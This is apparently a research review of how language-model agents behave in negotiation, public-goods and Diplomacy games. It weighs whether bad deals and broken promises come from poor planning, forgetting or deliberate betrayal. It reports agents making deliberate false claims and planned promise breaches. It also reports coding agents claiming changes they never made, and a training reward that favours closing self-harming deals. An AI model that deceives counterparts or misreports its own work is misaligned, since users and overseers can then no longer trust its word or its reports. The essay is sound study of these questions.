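Poor foresight can lead agents to take too much too soon from a shared resource, and it can also stop them from starting something worthwhile. *The Curse of Rationality in Dynamic Public Goods Games* studies a public-goods game in which contributions earn nothing during an initial phase, as when a group has to finish building something before anyone can use it. Qwen2.5-7B agents drifted towards free-riding and their groups stagnated, while Llama3-8B agents kept contributing and reached the profitable phase. The paper describes Qwen as the stronger reasoner and the result as a failure of highly rational agents.

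The selfish-expert standard makes that reading doubtful. Suppose each member must pay 10 units a round for five rounds, after which everyone receives 10 units a round for ten rounds. Each member would pay 50 in total and get back 100. An agent that looks only one round ahead never pays, because it sees only a cost in each of the first five rounds. A selfish expert pays if the project needs its share and it expects the others to pay theirs. An agent that refuses to pay could therefore be free-riding as an expert would, distrusting the others or failing to look ahead. Failing to look ahead is at least plausible for Qwen2.5-7B, which correctly worked out the next state of a different game in only 22 percent of quiz questions.

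In this game, numerical commitments, which the other agents could check, raised cooperation substantially and made it more stable, whereas vague slogans did little. External incentives could be ineffective during the building phase. The benefit of numerical commitments suggests that mistrust was part of the problem, since an agent can use a checkable promise to predict what the others will contribute. But a specific number also leaves the agent with less planning to do. To separate mistrust from poor planning, researchers could have Qwen play with scripted partners that always contribute their share, and tell Qwen that they will. If Qwen still refused to contribute when the project depended on it, neither mistrust nor competent selfishness would explain the refusal.

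## Why do negotiating models make impossible or self-harming offers?

A negotiator can judge any deal by comparing it with walking away, which is simpler than choosing a catch in a fishery, where the best choice depends on what everyone else will do for months. The negotiator's reservation value is the worst terms it should accept, because it would be better off walking away from anything worse. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a used laptop whose seller needs at least $900 and whose buyer can pay at most $1,200. The zone of possible agreement is the range of terms that leaves every party at least as well off as no deal, here any price from $900 to $1,200. At $1,050, each side gains $150. If the seller needs $1,100 and the buyer can pay only $850, no such zone exists and both should walk away.

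Negotiators can go wrong in four ways. A negotiator may make an impossible offer, promising something it doesn't have or that the rules exclude, such as a signing bonus above the company's cap. It may accept terms worse than no deal, for example by selling for $850 when it needs at least $900. The two sides may close a deal when no zone of possible agreement exists, which always harms at least one of them. Or they may walk away from a deal that would have helped both.

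Of these errors, only mistakenly walking away from a deal looks like conflict in a log. Harmful deals look like cooperation because the two sides haggled and then agreed. But an impossible offer can cause conflict later. If a supplier with 30 crates sells 50, the customer receives 20 too few, and this appears in the log as a broken promise.

### Selling at a loss

Bergemann and colleagues ran 15,000 negotiations among five models from 2025. Each model bargained as buyer and as seller against every model, including itself, over the same 600 products. A good deal existed for 400 of the products and not for the other 200. Agents used separate commands to make an offer, to accept or reject one, and to chat, so a price mentioned in chat never counted as an offer.

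When a good deal was possible, every model broke its own limit in less than 1 percent of negotiations. When none was possible, buyers did so in at most 0.4 percent, and sellers did so in 0 percent (o3) to 2.3 percent (GPT-4.1). The prompt stated the limit as a hard rule and made each agent recall it and calculate its gain before every move. The researchers did not rerun the tournament without that step, so we don't know how much the prompt contributed to these low rates.

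Bergemann and colleagues suggest that models have a systematic difficulty with the seller's role. Their percentages, converted into counts, show that almost all the bad sales involved the same buyer:

| Seller | Sales below its limit to o3 (of 200) | Sales below its limit to the other four buyers (of 800) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 23 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7 | 0 |
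| DeepSeek-V3 | 1 | 5 |
| o3 | 0 | 0 |

In these negotiations o3 almost never broke its own limit. It bargained competently for a low price, and its interests did conflict with the seller's, but the seller lost money because it failed to refuse the deal.

It is unclear why sellers gave in to o3 in particular. The paper points to aggressive anchoring, opening with an extreme price to shift the other side's expectations. o3 did this as a seller, opening at about three times its limit. But when o3 was the buyer, its first offers were no harsher than Gemini 2.5 Pro's, and no seller went below its limit for Gemini when a good deal was impossible. o3 may have offered sellers something the score ignored. An offer could include a side offer, and the prompt encouraged agents to explore bonuses and bundles, but only the price counted. A seller that accepted $50 below its limit in return for a promise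 of repeat business would be scored as irrational. Someone could check the transcripts for such deals.

### Good deals that fell through

Agents missed good deals more often than they made harmful ones. They failed to agree in about 6 percent of the negotiations where a good deal existed, and reached a deal in at most 1.3 percent of those where none existed.

Sensible bargaining can still end without a deal. Neither side knows the other's limit, so a buyer who could pay $1,200 for a laptop may reasonably hold out at $950 and sometimes lose it. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that, under these conditions, no voluntary way of trading without outside subsidy can secure every deal that would benefit both sides.

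Tough bargaining is a poor explanation for why Gemini 2.5 Flash missed more deals than any other buyer, failing to close 13.6 percent. In the deals it did close, it gave ground faster than any other buyer and kept only 24 percent of the available gain. As a buyer, o3 kept 47 percent and missed only 2 percent of deals.

Some negotiations fail even though neither side refuses a deal. In *Evaluating Language Model Agency Through Negotiations*, Davidson, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) had models from 2023 negotiate one or two issues, such as the rent on a flat, for up to ten rounds. Agents could offer only values listed in their private payoff tables, and both scored zero if they failed to agree on even one issue. A pair that settled the rent but not the move-in date would therefore score the same as a pair that settled nothing.

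Agents also had to signal agreement with a fixed phrase. Davidson and colleagues recorded a "soft" agreement when the two agents' internal positions matched and a "hard" one when both also used the phrase. When Claude 2 negotiated with itself, it reached soft agreement in 61 percent of games but hard agreement in only 26 percent. Counting only hard agreements would have raised the failure rate from 39 to 74 percent.

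GPT-4 followed the instructions perfectly but reached soft agreement in only 28 percent of its games against itself. Those games lasted 9.6 rounds on average, so most of the failures probably came from running out of rounds. The models also struggled most with cooperative bargaining, in which both agents want the same thing on some issue or can trade concessions that matter little to one side. Those games should have been easier if opposed interests had been the main obstacle.

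A harness can also turn a harmful deal into a missed one if it stops agents from accepting offers outside their limits, as the freight market's harness did.

### Adding up a package

An agent negotiating over a single price can check a deal with one comparison. A job offer combines salary, bonus, start date, location and other terms, so the agent has to add up what they are worth. Suppose a candidate's alternative job is worth 70 points. An offer worth 40 points for salary, 15 for bonus and 10 for location totals 65, so the candidate should refuse it. An agent that mistakenly gets a total of 75 will accept the worse job even though it is trying to do well.

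*PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested this with scenarios adapted from business-school courses. It first screened 232 models, each negotiating against a copy of itself. In one scenario, a buyer insists on full freedom to change how a site is used, while the seller insists on preserving its current use. Their price limits overlap, so they can agree on a price without noticing that no deal is possible. Over six runs each, 149 models walked away every time, while the other 83 each had at least one run in which they didn't.

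Always walking away is the right result here, but a model that rarely closes any deal would also achieve it. In the next test, a job negotiation, only 20 of the 149 models reached a valid deal in all six runs. A deal was valid if both sides recorded identical terms, respected limits such as a cap on bonuses, and ended up better off than with no deal. Requiring success in all six runs is strict, since a model that succeeds 90 percent of the time would manage it only about half the time (0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53).

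The main experiment used 13 models, including some newer ones. After each negotiation over several issues, each agent reported its own score, and the researchers compared it with the true score.

| Model | Own score correct | Deals at least as good as walking away |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 5.4% | 96.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.0% | 96.1% |
| Grok 3 | 15.3% | 97.0% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 44.8% | 93.0% |
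| The other nine | 80.0–100% | 99.6–100% |

The four models that were worst at adding up their score also accepted a loss most often. When they haggled over a single price, with nothing to add up, they stayed within their limits in at least 99 percent of deals. This is good evidence that arithmetic errors cause some self-harming deals, although it comes from only a few models. Even GPT-4.1, which nearly always got its score wrong, rarely accepted a loss, presumably because a rough total is enough unless the package is close to the limit.

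Arithmetic can't be the whole explanation. *PieArena* also tested agents with private notes for tracking the negotiation and planning the next move. With these notes, GPT-4.1's share of losing deals rose from 3.2 to 10.4 percent, while its accuracy barely changed.

### A reward for closing

A model may also accept a bad deal because it is too agreeable. Bergemann and colleagues attribute such failures to a mismatch between negotiation and earlier training that rewards fluent, agreeable text. They did not test that explanation directly, but their training experiment shows how a reward can favour closing deals over walking away.

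They took two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, and first trained them to imitate negotiations that DeepSeek-R1 had conducted with itself. They then used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many negotiations and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. The opponent was GPT-4.1, and the score was

reward = 0.5 × readable commands + 0.5 × commands that ran + 0.5 × consistency + share of the gain.

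Each component runs from 0 to 1. The share of the gain is zero if there is no deal or if the model accepts a price beyond its own limit. A laptop seller who needs at least $1,100 and accepts $850 loses $250 but scores zero, the same as for walking away. A seller who needs at least $900 and sells for $950 to a buyer who would have paid $1,200 scores 50/300, or about 0.17. On this component, closing a deal never scores lower than walking away and can score higher.

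The consistency component doesn't correct this, because it doesn't check offers against the agent's own limit. It penalises accepting an offer worse than one the agent has already rejected, or offering the other side worse terms than it has already turned down. A seller can therefore accept a price far below its minimum and still get full marks for consistency.

The table shows the effect on the two models as sellers. The 14B figures come from negotiations with GPT-4.1 where a good deal existed, and the overall share is the product of the two columns before it. The last column gives the range across two opponents, GPT-4.1 and o3-mini, in negotiations where no good deal existed.

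| Stage | 14B: deals closed | 14B: share of gain per deal | 14B: share of gain overall | 8B: harmful deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 97.3% | 39.4% | 38.3% | 4.0% |
| After imitation | 49.3% | 58.0% | 28.6% | 0.25–0.5% |
| After reinforcement learning | 99.0% | 40.2% | 39.8% | 4.0–6.5% |

After imitation training, the 14B seller missed half of the good deals. It would look like a hardliner in a log, and it did get more from each deal it closed, but not enough to make up for the deals it missed. Its tough bargaining therefore left it worse off by its own objective.

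Reinforcement learning reversed this and brought back the 8B seller's harmful deals. The 14B seller made harmful deals in at most 0.25 percent of cases at every stage, so the reward allows them but doesn't make them inevitable. Bergemann and colleagues propose adding an explicit penalty for deals that break the agent's limit.

A habit of closing deals is a disposition, though not a hostile one. Better arithmetic will not help a seller that has worked out that $850 is below its limit and accepts anyway. The same sale is a capability failure if the seller misread or miscalculated its limit.

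### Shopping on a budget

Similar mistakes would cost people money if they let agents shop for them. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models negotiate simulated sales of real electronics, vehicles and property. The buyer's budget ranged from 120 percent of the retail price down to 80 percent of the seller's wholesale cost. At the lowest budget, any deal would put the buyer over budget or the seller below cost.

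Some buyers exceeded their budgets, and some sellers accepted less than the product had cost them. Other pairs kept repeating themselves without reaching a deal. Some buyers also offered more than the retail price, which a check on the budget alone can miss. For example, an agent with a $1,200 budget can pay $1,100 for a $1,000 camera and stay within its limit. But the agent has access to the retail price, and if a shop will sell the camera for $1,000, that is the agent's reservation value, even though its budget is higher.

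Buyers with large budgets also settled more readily and got smaller discounts, although they were told to get the lowest possible price. The seller couldn't see the budget, so a buyer with more money could have bargained just as a poorer one did. Part of the difference may be a selection effect, because a tight budget rules out deals with small discounts.

A weakness of this study is that it relied on GPT-4o to extract the price from each of the agents' ordinary conversations and decide whether the buyer had accepted. If GPT-4o mistook a hypothetical price for an offer, the results could show an overrun that no agent had agreed to. Bergemann and colleagues avoid this problem by using separate commands.

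### Forgotten limits, swapped roles and pressure

An agent could plausibly know its limit at the start and drift away from it over a long negotiation, but the evidence is indirect because none of these studies reports how often agents broke their limits in each round. In *PieArena*, the added notes lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy in calculating its own score from 80 to 57 percent. The paper suggests that the longer prompt overloaded the model. A direct test would compare how often agents break their limits in early and late rounds, then rerun the late rounds with the limit restated just before the agent moves.

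An agent may also lose track of which side it is on. A buyer that starts arguing for the seller would look generous in the log. *PieArena* lists failure to keep an assigned role as one reason for excluding models after the first screening, but does not report how many models failed this way or how it affected their deals.

Pressure from the other side is easier to study when the opponent is a fixed program. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had 13 models bargain with simulated opponents whose limits and behaviour the researchers had specified. Some opponents bargained hard, so comparing a model's results against them with its results against calmer ones can show how well it withstands pressure. Using the same opponents for every model also avoids a problem in Bergemann and colleagues' tournament, where a seller's record depended heavily on whether it met o3.

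Zhang and colleagues score negotiations where a good deal exists separately from those where none does. They also check for prices outside the permitted range, breaches of the agent's own limit, and illegal moves such as accepting before the other side has offered anything. The leading models closed nearly all the available deals but differed in how well they kept to these constraints. A high deal rate therefore doesn't show that a model negotiates within its limits.

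### Mistake, bluff or anchor?

An offer that looks foolish may be deliberate. As a seller, o3 opened at three times its limit, a price many buyers could not pay. It then made large concessions and finished with the highest share of the gain and the highest deal rate of the five sellers. Its opening price was an anchor, so it would have been wrong to count it as an impossible offer caused by a lack of skill.

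To judge whether an offer is a bluff, it helps to ask whom it would hurt if the other side accepted it. A binding offer beyond the agent's own limit makes a poor bluff, because acceptance could lock the agent into a loss. With an extreme price in its own favour, the agent may only lose the deal. The test is much weaker in free conversation, where the agent can later say that it was only suggesting an idea.

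An agent's private reasoning can help explain why it made a false statement. Suppose a seller who needs $900 tells the buyer that it can't go below $1,000. If its private notes list the limit as $900, it is probably bluffing, whereas a noted limit of $1,000 suggests that it misread its instructions. Bergemann and colleagues had agents write a private thought before each command. Davidson and colleagues had agents note which offers they would accept, and counted an inconsistency when an agent asked for less than its noted minimum, which is hard to explain as a bluff. Claude 2 scored 0.79 out of 1 for consistency on this measure.

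A model's notes may not reflect how it chose its move, so evidence from its other behaviour is useful. *PieArena* used a judge model, which could see each side's private facts, to count materially false claims. In negotiations over several issues, GPT-5.2 made about 33 per 100 messages and GPT-4.1 about 31. GPT-5.2 always calculated its own score correctly, so miscounting probably does not explain its false claims. GPT-4.1 almost never did, so some of its false claims may have been honest errors.

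Another model, o4-mini, made about 6 false claims per 100 messages when negotiating several issues and 47 when haggling over a price. Haggling over a price involves easier arithmetic, so false claims should have been rarer there if the model had only been miscalculating. *PieArena* suggests that price haggling leaves more room for bluffing because the other side can't check claims about costs or rival quotes.

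Bluffing can also produce a real conflict. If the laptop seller insists on $1,250, the buyer insists on $850 and both eventually quit, they lose a deal that would have helped them both. If each agent wrote the correct limit in its notes and decided there to hold out for more, the loss came from competing aims, even if one of them pushed too hard. But if the seller wrote down $1,250 as its minimum, it walked away because it was mistaken about its own limit.

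## When a model breaks a promise in Diplomacy, did it betray or forget?

In Diplomacy, seven players command the European powers on the eve of the First World War. They compete for 34 territories called supply centres, which determine how many armies and fleets each player can keep. A player who holds 18 wins. Each spring and autumn, the players negotiate, mostly in private, and then all submit written orders at once. The orders don't have to match what they said. Breaking a promise can be good play, so a model that does it on purpose may only be trying to win, as instructed in its prompt.

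Diplomacy has no dice. The larger force wins a battle and ties go to the defender, so a lone army can't drive out another unless a second unit uses its turn to support the attack. *Linguistic Harbingers of Betrayal* (Niculae, Kumar and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of an English army in Belgium attacking a German army in the Ruhr. If a French army in Burgundy supports the attack, England wins by two to one, and otherwise the attack fails.

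Suppose France promises this support, but Germany still holds the Ruhr after the orders take effect. France may have betrayed England, perhaps by sending its army to seize Belgium instead. It may have forgotten the promise by the time it wrote its orders. Or it may have promised the help of an army in Paris, which does not border the Ruhr and so cannot support an attack there. *Empty Commitments* (2026) is about promises of this last kind, which were already impossible to keep when the agent made them.

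France may also have tried to help and failed. If it wrote an order supporting an attack from Belgium on Munich, the harness would reject the order because the two provinces do not border each other. Even a correct order would fail if a German army in Munich attacked Burgundy, because an attack on a supporting unit cancels its support. And if England attacked Holland instead, France's order would have nothing to support.

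### How judges count betrayals

In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) built a harness that lets ordinary language models play the full game. To measure betrayal, they followed four models as each played France in eight games, and used two copies of GPT-4o as judges. The first judge picked out France's promises and sorted them into four types. When it found several candidates, the researchers kept the one it was most confident about. The second judge compared each promise with France's next set of orders to decide whether France had kept it.

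The table shows the share of promises that the second judge counted as broken.

| Model | Neutrality (staying out of a conflict) | Defence (not attacking, or protecting) | Offence (attacking together) | Support (backing another unit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.4% | 18.9% | 59.8% | 65.8% |
| Mistral Small | 23.2% | 28.7% | 78.1% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3 | 25.3% | 34.1% | 62.3% | 74.4% |
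| Kimi K2 | 29.9% | 49.3% | 61.6% | 71.8% |

Averaged over games, the rates ranged from 35.2 percent for Gemini to 51.2 percent for Kimi K2. Duffy and colleagues suggest that models make promises they can easily keep, and break the ones that would most limit their freedom.

But the types of promise also differ in how much skill they take to keep. An army can keep a neutrality promise by doing almost anything except attacking, whereas a support promise requires one exact order. A model that picked legal orders at random would keep most of its neutrality promises and break nearly all its support promises, which is roughly the pattern in the table.

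The judges' instructions make this worse by treating a failure to act, such as not providing promised support, as a broken promise, just like an attack on a partner. The harness also orders a unit to hold when the model's answer is late or unusable, which breaks a promise of support but keeps a promise of neutrality.

Some of the "promises" were probably not promises. The first judge had to consider phrases such as "Let's..." and "We should...", so it could record a proposal that the other player had turned down. It also had to consider conditional promises, which bind France only if the other side does its part. The second judge looked only at the next orders, so it could mark a promise about next year as broken this season.

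Duffy and colleagues checked GPT-4o's judgments of 50 messages by running it at three settings of randomness. The runs agreed 84 percent of the time, which is moderate agreement after correcting for chance (κ = 0.5). This check measures only how consistent GPT-4o is, and it could be consistently wrong about what counts as a betrayal.

### How many of the betrayals could be errors?

Duffy and colleagues report two figures that help with a rough estimate. The game engine rejected 6 to 14 percent of the models' orders as invalid. Among the top models, only about half of the orders to support another unit's move succeeded. The rest failed mostly because an attack cancelled the support, the supporting unit lost its own territory, or the order was legal but had no effect.

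Kimi K2 kept 28 percent of its support promises. If the judge counted any valid support order as a kept promise, and the engine rejected 14 percent of the orders that Kimi K2 meant as support, then the model tried to keep about 33 percent (0.28 ÷ 0.86). If the judge counted only support that worked, and half of Kimi K2's support orders worked, then the model tried to keep about 56 percent (0.28 ÷ 0.5). Invalid orders and other players' moves would therefore explain between 6 and 39 percent of its broken support promises. In the remaining cases it never wrote the order, perhaps because it changed its mind, forgot, or could not work out what to write.

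The true share of errors may be higher, because the prompt listed the ways a model's units could support one another but not the ways they could support other powers' units. The model had to work those out from the map, and France's promises of support presumably often depended on them.

Forgetting is also plausible. After each negotiation, the harness asked the model for a summary and warned that it would not see the full conversation when it wrote its orders. A promise that did not make it into the summary could easily be lost. (A published template for the order prompt does have a slot for the round's messages, so it is unclear how much the models could still read.)

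Passivity could explain some of the other broken promises. With the baseline prompt, 59 percent of Mistral Small's orders told a unit to stay where it was, and a model that mostly stays put will break most of its promises to attack. More forceful prompts cut that share to 24 percent and made the model's support orders succeed more often.

The neutrality column is better evidence about disposition, because a model usually has to act to break a promise of neutrality. Kimi K2 broke these promises almost three times as often as Gemini, although the two models had similar rates for offence and support. Kimi K2 also made many more promises to attack, but this explains little of the gap in their overall rates. With Gemini's mix of promises, Kimi K2's rate would have fallen only from 51 to 48 percent. So Kimi K2 seems more willing than Gemini to move against players it has reassured, at least over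 eight games with a prompt instructing every model to expand aggressively.

Duffy and colleagues describe one of Kimi K2's betrayals. In autumn 1906, Kimi K2, playing France, demanded that Italy pull back two armies and offered peace in return. Italy complied, and in spring 1908 France invaded. Kimi K2 had noted in its private diary that its army in Tuscany threatened Italy and that moving to Rome would disrupt Italy's position. The attack was clearly deliberate, but the agreement, by then three turns old, does not appear in the quoted diary entry. Kimi K2 may have decided to break the deal, or it may have planned a sensible attack without remembering the deal.

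A stricter definition would avoid many of these doubts. In their study of 249 online games between people, Niculae and colleagues counted a betrayal only when two players had repeatedly supported each other over at least three seasons and the friendship then ended in at least two hostile acts. They also ignored ambiguous moves. When two players send units into the same empty territory, for example, they may be fighting over it or working together to keep it empty. Under this definition, one missing support order is not a betrayal. But it misses players who lie early, before they have built a friendship.

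### Recording the plan before the talk

It helps to know what a player intended before anyone made a promise. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) recorded players' intentions in 24 games between people and Cicero, Meta's 2022 Diplomacy program. People entered their planned orders before each negotiation, and the researchers logged Cicero's plans from its software. A parser translated the messages into moves. The researchers counted a commitment as broken if a player promised or agreed to a move that was missing from the player's final orders.

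A broken commitment in Diplomacy can be an honest mistake, but a player who apologises for mistyping an order may be lying about the typo.

Wongkamjan and colleagues used the recorded plans to measure persuasion, but they could also have used them to separate sincere broken commitments from insincere ones. Suppose Germany plans to enter the North Sea, promises England that it will go to Sweden, and then enters the North Sea. Germany didn't change its plan after making the promise, so the promise was probably insincere, or at best absent-minded. If Germany was already planning to go to Sweden when it promised to, and then went to Denmark to block a French attack, it probably meant what it said.

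Cicero broke a commitment in 0.76 percent of its messages to people. People did so in 1.2 percent of their messages to Cicero and 1.5 percent of their messages to each other. These figures are not directly comparable to the 35 to 51 percent in Duffy and colleagues' study, because they are shares of all messages, most of which contain no promise. Cicero also generates its messages from a set of planned moves, so its messages and orders start out matched, whereas the models in the other study had to keep them matched themselves. Wongkamjan and colleagues' detector also made errors. About half of the commitments it flagged as broken were false alarms, and it missed 29 percent of those that were actually broken.

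Human players marked 14.4 percent of Cicero's messages as lies, compared with 7.1 percent of messages from other people, even though Cicero broke fewer commitments. They knew that a computer was in the game. Lies include more than broken commitments, but the difference is a reason to be careful about judging a program treacherous from reading a log.

### Forgetting a deal and reneging on one

The clearest example of a forgotten agreement comes from a simpler game. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026), two agents shared a supply of materials that each needed for its own projects. They exchanged up to five messages each and then placed their orders separately. If their combined orders exceeded the supply of any material, both scored zero for the round.

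In one round, an agent proposed to take 2 stone and 8 wood and leave its partner 8 stone and 2 wood. The partner agreed. When the first agent placed its order, it worked out a new plan from scratch in its private reasoning and settled on all 10 units of wood. The partner's 2 brought the total to 12, so both got nothing. Under its own proposal, the agent would have scored 9. It remembered some of the conversation, because it assumed that its partner would take "around 5-8 stone as discussed", but it had lost the part about wood.

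Yao and colleagues call this proposer amnesia and distinguish it from cases where an agent drops a deal because it has seen a better option. In their example of such a case, an agent had offered to take 6 of the 10 units of stone and leave 4. It then noticed that with all 10 it could run its best project three times, for 27 points, and announced that it would take them. Although this looks like a betrayal, the agent also mistakenly reasoned that its partner could still get the stone it wanted. The partner had already placed its order by then, and if it had bought its 4 units as planned, both agents would have scored zero.

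A model acting as judge found abandoned agreements in 17.1 percent of all 2,880 rounds and in 41.7 percent of the rounds where the agents ordered too much. Yao and colleagues do not say how many of these were amnesia and how many were reneging. They did test whether the agents were confused about each other's needs by showing each agent the other's projects. Misunderstandings fell from 37.5 to 1.0 percent of rounds, but abandoned agreements only fell from 14.8 to 13.8 percent, so most of the abandonment must have had a cause other than this confusion.

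A forgotten deal can also start a real conflict. In another round, an agent wrote privately that its partner had lied about which material it would buy and could no longer be trusted. The agent then told the partner it would buy one material and bought another. The partner may not have meant to mislead the agent, but the second breach was probably deliberate.

Agents may also lose track of whether a promise still holds. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) reports that smaller models keep promises that the other party has already released them from, while larger ones drop a promise when anyone tells them it no longer applies. In Diplomacy, Italy could tell France that England no longer needs French help, and a French agent that believed this would abandon England without meaning to harm it.

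### Broken promises between teammates

If agents break promises even when they gain nothing by it, a broken promise alone is weak evidence of betrayal. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu et al., 2026) tested pairs of coding agents on 652 tasks. Each agent added a different feature to its own copy of the same program, and the two could message each other as they worked. The harness then merged their changes and tested both features. If either feature failed, both agents failed, so neither could gain by letting the other down. Pairs running on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded about 25 percent of the time, roughly half as often as one agent adding both features.

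The researchers read 50 failed runs by hand and attributed 32 percent of the failures to commitments that agents had not kept or had not made checkable. In one run, an agent promised to add a check at lines 100 to 104 and later reported that it had done so, but the merged program had no such check. In another, an agent said it had added two settings to a function but had added only one, and the program crashed when it tried to use the other.

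In a competitive game, a false report like this would look like a lie to gain an advantage. Here it harmed only the team. The agent may have confused planning the change with making it, or claimed to have finished because coding agents usually end a task that way.

Some of these agents may have kept their word. In one run, an agent added two functions, but its partner rewrote the same part of the file, and the functions were lost when the harness merged the changes. The merge reported no conflict. Similarly, in Diplomacy, France can order the support it promised from Burgundy, but the support fails if Germany attacks Burgundy.

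The 32 percent is a share of failed runs, while the Diplomacy figures are shares of promises, so subtracting it from them would not give the rate of deliberate betrayal. A closer comparison would count every promise in CooperBench and report how many the agents kept. If coding agents broke 60 percent of their promises to do something for a teammate, a similar rate in Diplomacy could be explained without deliberate betrayal.

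*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) does count promises, although its agents were competitors in a simulated market. They often promised to send each other money or goods, and carried out 31.5 percent of the 467 promises they made in ordinary emails and 56.9 percent of the 58 they made in emails that the study labelled misaligned. If bad intentions were the main reason for broken promises, we would expect agents to keep a smaller share of the promises in misaligned emails. But keeping a promise meant giving up money or goods, and an agent may be keener to do that for a scheme that benefits it, so unwillingness could still explain some of the difference.

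### Which tests have been run?

The simplest way to rule out forgetting is to repeat the promise when the agent chooses its move. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* with nine models in six one-round games. Before choosing its real move, each model was shown its own public announcement and those of the other players. The models still broke the promise in 56.6 percent of cases, which forgetting explains poorly. However, the researchers had assigned the announcements, so the models had not chosen the promises they broke, and the models had been told to maximise their own payout. The study also had no version without the reminder, so we don't know how much a reminder helps.

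The same study checked whether each breach benefited the player who made it. In its fishing game, five players can catch up to 5 fish each, and everyone gets nothing if the total goes above 15. Suppose a player has announced a catch of 3. If the others have announced 2 each, it can take 5 and gain 2 fish without hurting anyone. If they have announced 3 each, taking even one extra fish pushes the total above 15, and the player loses its own 3.

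The models broke their promises in 72.9 percent of cases where they could profit without harming the group, and in 38.4 percent of cases where the profit came at the group's expense. They did so least often, in 19.3 percent of cases, when a breach helped neither the model nor the group. Shi and colleagues attributed many of these last breaches to errors about thresholds, though a few may be gambles. For example, in a game where one player must volunteer for everyone's sake, a player who backs out may hope that somebody else will step in.

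Because Diplomacy involves no chance, a researcher could check whether France gained by breaking its promise. They could replace France's actual order with the promised one, keep the other six powers' orders the same, and calculate exactly how the season would have ended. If France lost ground by breaking its word, or gained nothing, the broken promise is more likely to have been a mistake, though France might have accepted a small loss now to keep England weak.

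Comparing a model's private plans with its public messages gives better evidence of intent. In *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), groups of five agents wrote private plans, made announcements and then acted, over ten rounds. When GPT-5.2 played a game about splitting a restaurant bill, it broke its announcement 96.7 percent of the time, and over 96 percent of those breaches were already in its private plan. In the volunteering game, only 4.5 percent of its breaches were in the plan, and it seems to have changed its plan after hearing the others.

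A planned breach isn't always hostile. In the restaurant game, Llama 4 Maverick kept announcing that it would order the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one, which left all five agents better off. Written plans are also no more reliable than negotiators' private notes. The prompt here had separate items for the intended action and the planned announcement, which may have suggested that the two should differ.

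An agent can also break its word because it has mixed up the options. *From Apology to Action* (2026) describes a game in which option A meant defection, but Claude described both players choosing A as cooperation. An agent confused in this way could promise to cooperate, choose A and believe it had kept its promise. Asking the agent to name the option it promised just before it acts would expose the mistake.

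The summary prompt in Duffy and colleagues' harness already has each model state which moves it has agreed to and whether it intends to carry them out. Those answers could be used to sort broken promises into three groups. If the model states that it will break the promise, the breach was deliberate. If the summary omits the promise, the model probably forgot it. If the model meant to keep the promise but gave the wrong order, it made an execution error. The researchers used the models' private notes for case studies instead, so nobody has published that breakdown.

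Their harness can also replay a single turn up to 120 times for less than $10, which they used to compare prompts and methods of persuasion. The same tool could replay the turns in which France broke a promise, with one added line stating what it had promised. If France then kept its word much more often, it had probably forgotten. The line should also state that France is free to break the promise, because otherwise the model may take the reminder as an instruction.

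Tone is another possible clue. Niculae and colleagues found that people who were about to betray an ally wrote more positively and politely than the victim did. Someone who has forgotten a promise has no reason to do this. But the clue may not carry over to models, since *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (Li, Ng and colleagues, 2025) found large differences between the negotiating styles of people and the three models tested.

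None of the Diplomacy studies varied the delay between a promise and the order that should fulfil it. A researcher could do this by keeping the board the same and adding unrelated messages between the two. If agents broke more promises as more messages were added, the likely cause would be forgetting, since unrelated messages give an agent no new reason to betray anyone. Comparing promises for this season with promises for next year would not be enough, because the board changes in the meantime and a sincere player may have good reasons to reconsider.

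## What changes when agents are given a calculator, a ledger or the right answer?

If a Diplomacy player is reminded of its promise just before it moves, it does not have to remember the promise itself. Researchers can take over other mental tasks in the same way, without changing the payoffs or the objective, and see whether the failure disappears. A rerun with one element removed, added or automated is called an ablation, and a source that gives the agent a correct answer is called an oracle. The element can also be an action, as when Yadav and colleagues automated one side of an exchange.

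Some aids do much more of the work than others. At a full GovSim lake, they might look like this:

| Aid | What the agent gets | What it still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Restated rules | "Whatever is left doubles, up to 100 tons" | Remember, calculate, look ahead, choose |
| Ledger | All past catches and the agreed limit | Calculate, look ahead, choose |
| Calculator | The answer to any sum it enters | Decide which sums to enter, choose |
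| Forecast | "If all five take 20 tons, the lake will be empty" | Compare the alternatives, choose |
| List of who benefits | "At 10 tons each, all five earn more this year than at 20" | Choose |
| Recommended action | "Take 10 tons" | Comply or not |

The aids lower in the table are more likely to fix a failure, but it is harder to tell why they worked. A restated rule gives the agent only a fact. A list of who benefits also suggests that somebody cares who benefits, so the agent may take it as a hint about what the designers want. An agent that follows a recommendation may simply be obeying it. It therefore makes sense to try the aids in order from the top of the table and stop at the first one that works.

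Hints about what to want can greatly change how agents behave. In one experiment in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, agents voted on a law that would expel one member of their fishing community. The law stayed the same, but most ballots carried one of eleven short notes. Notes saying that expulsion was allowed, or explaining how far the lake fell short, barely changed the votes. A note about duty to the community raised agents' willingness to accept their own removal by about 36 percentage points. When the lake could not feed everyone, agents accepted removal in 91 percent of votes after that note, 34 percent with no note and 2.5 percent after a note about self-interest. An aid that also suggests a goal could therefore change a group's behaviour substantially without making the agents more capable.

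### Better records can make play more selfish

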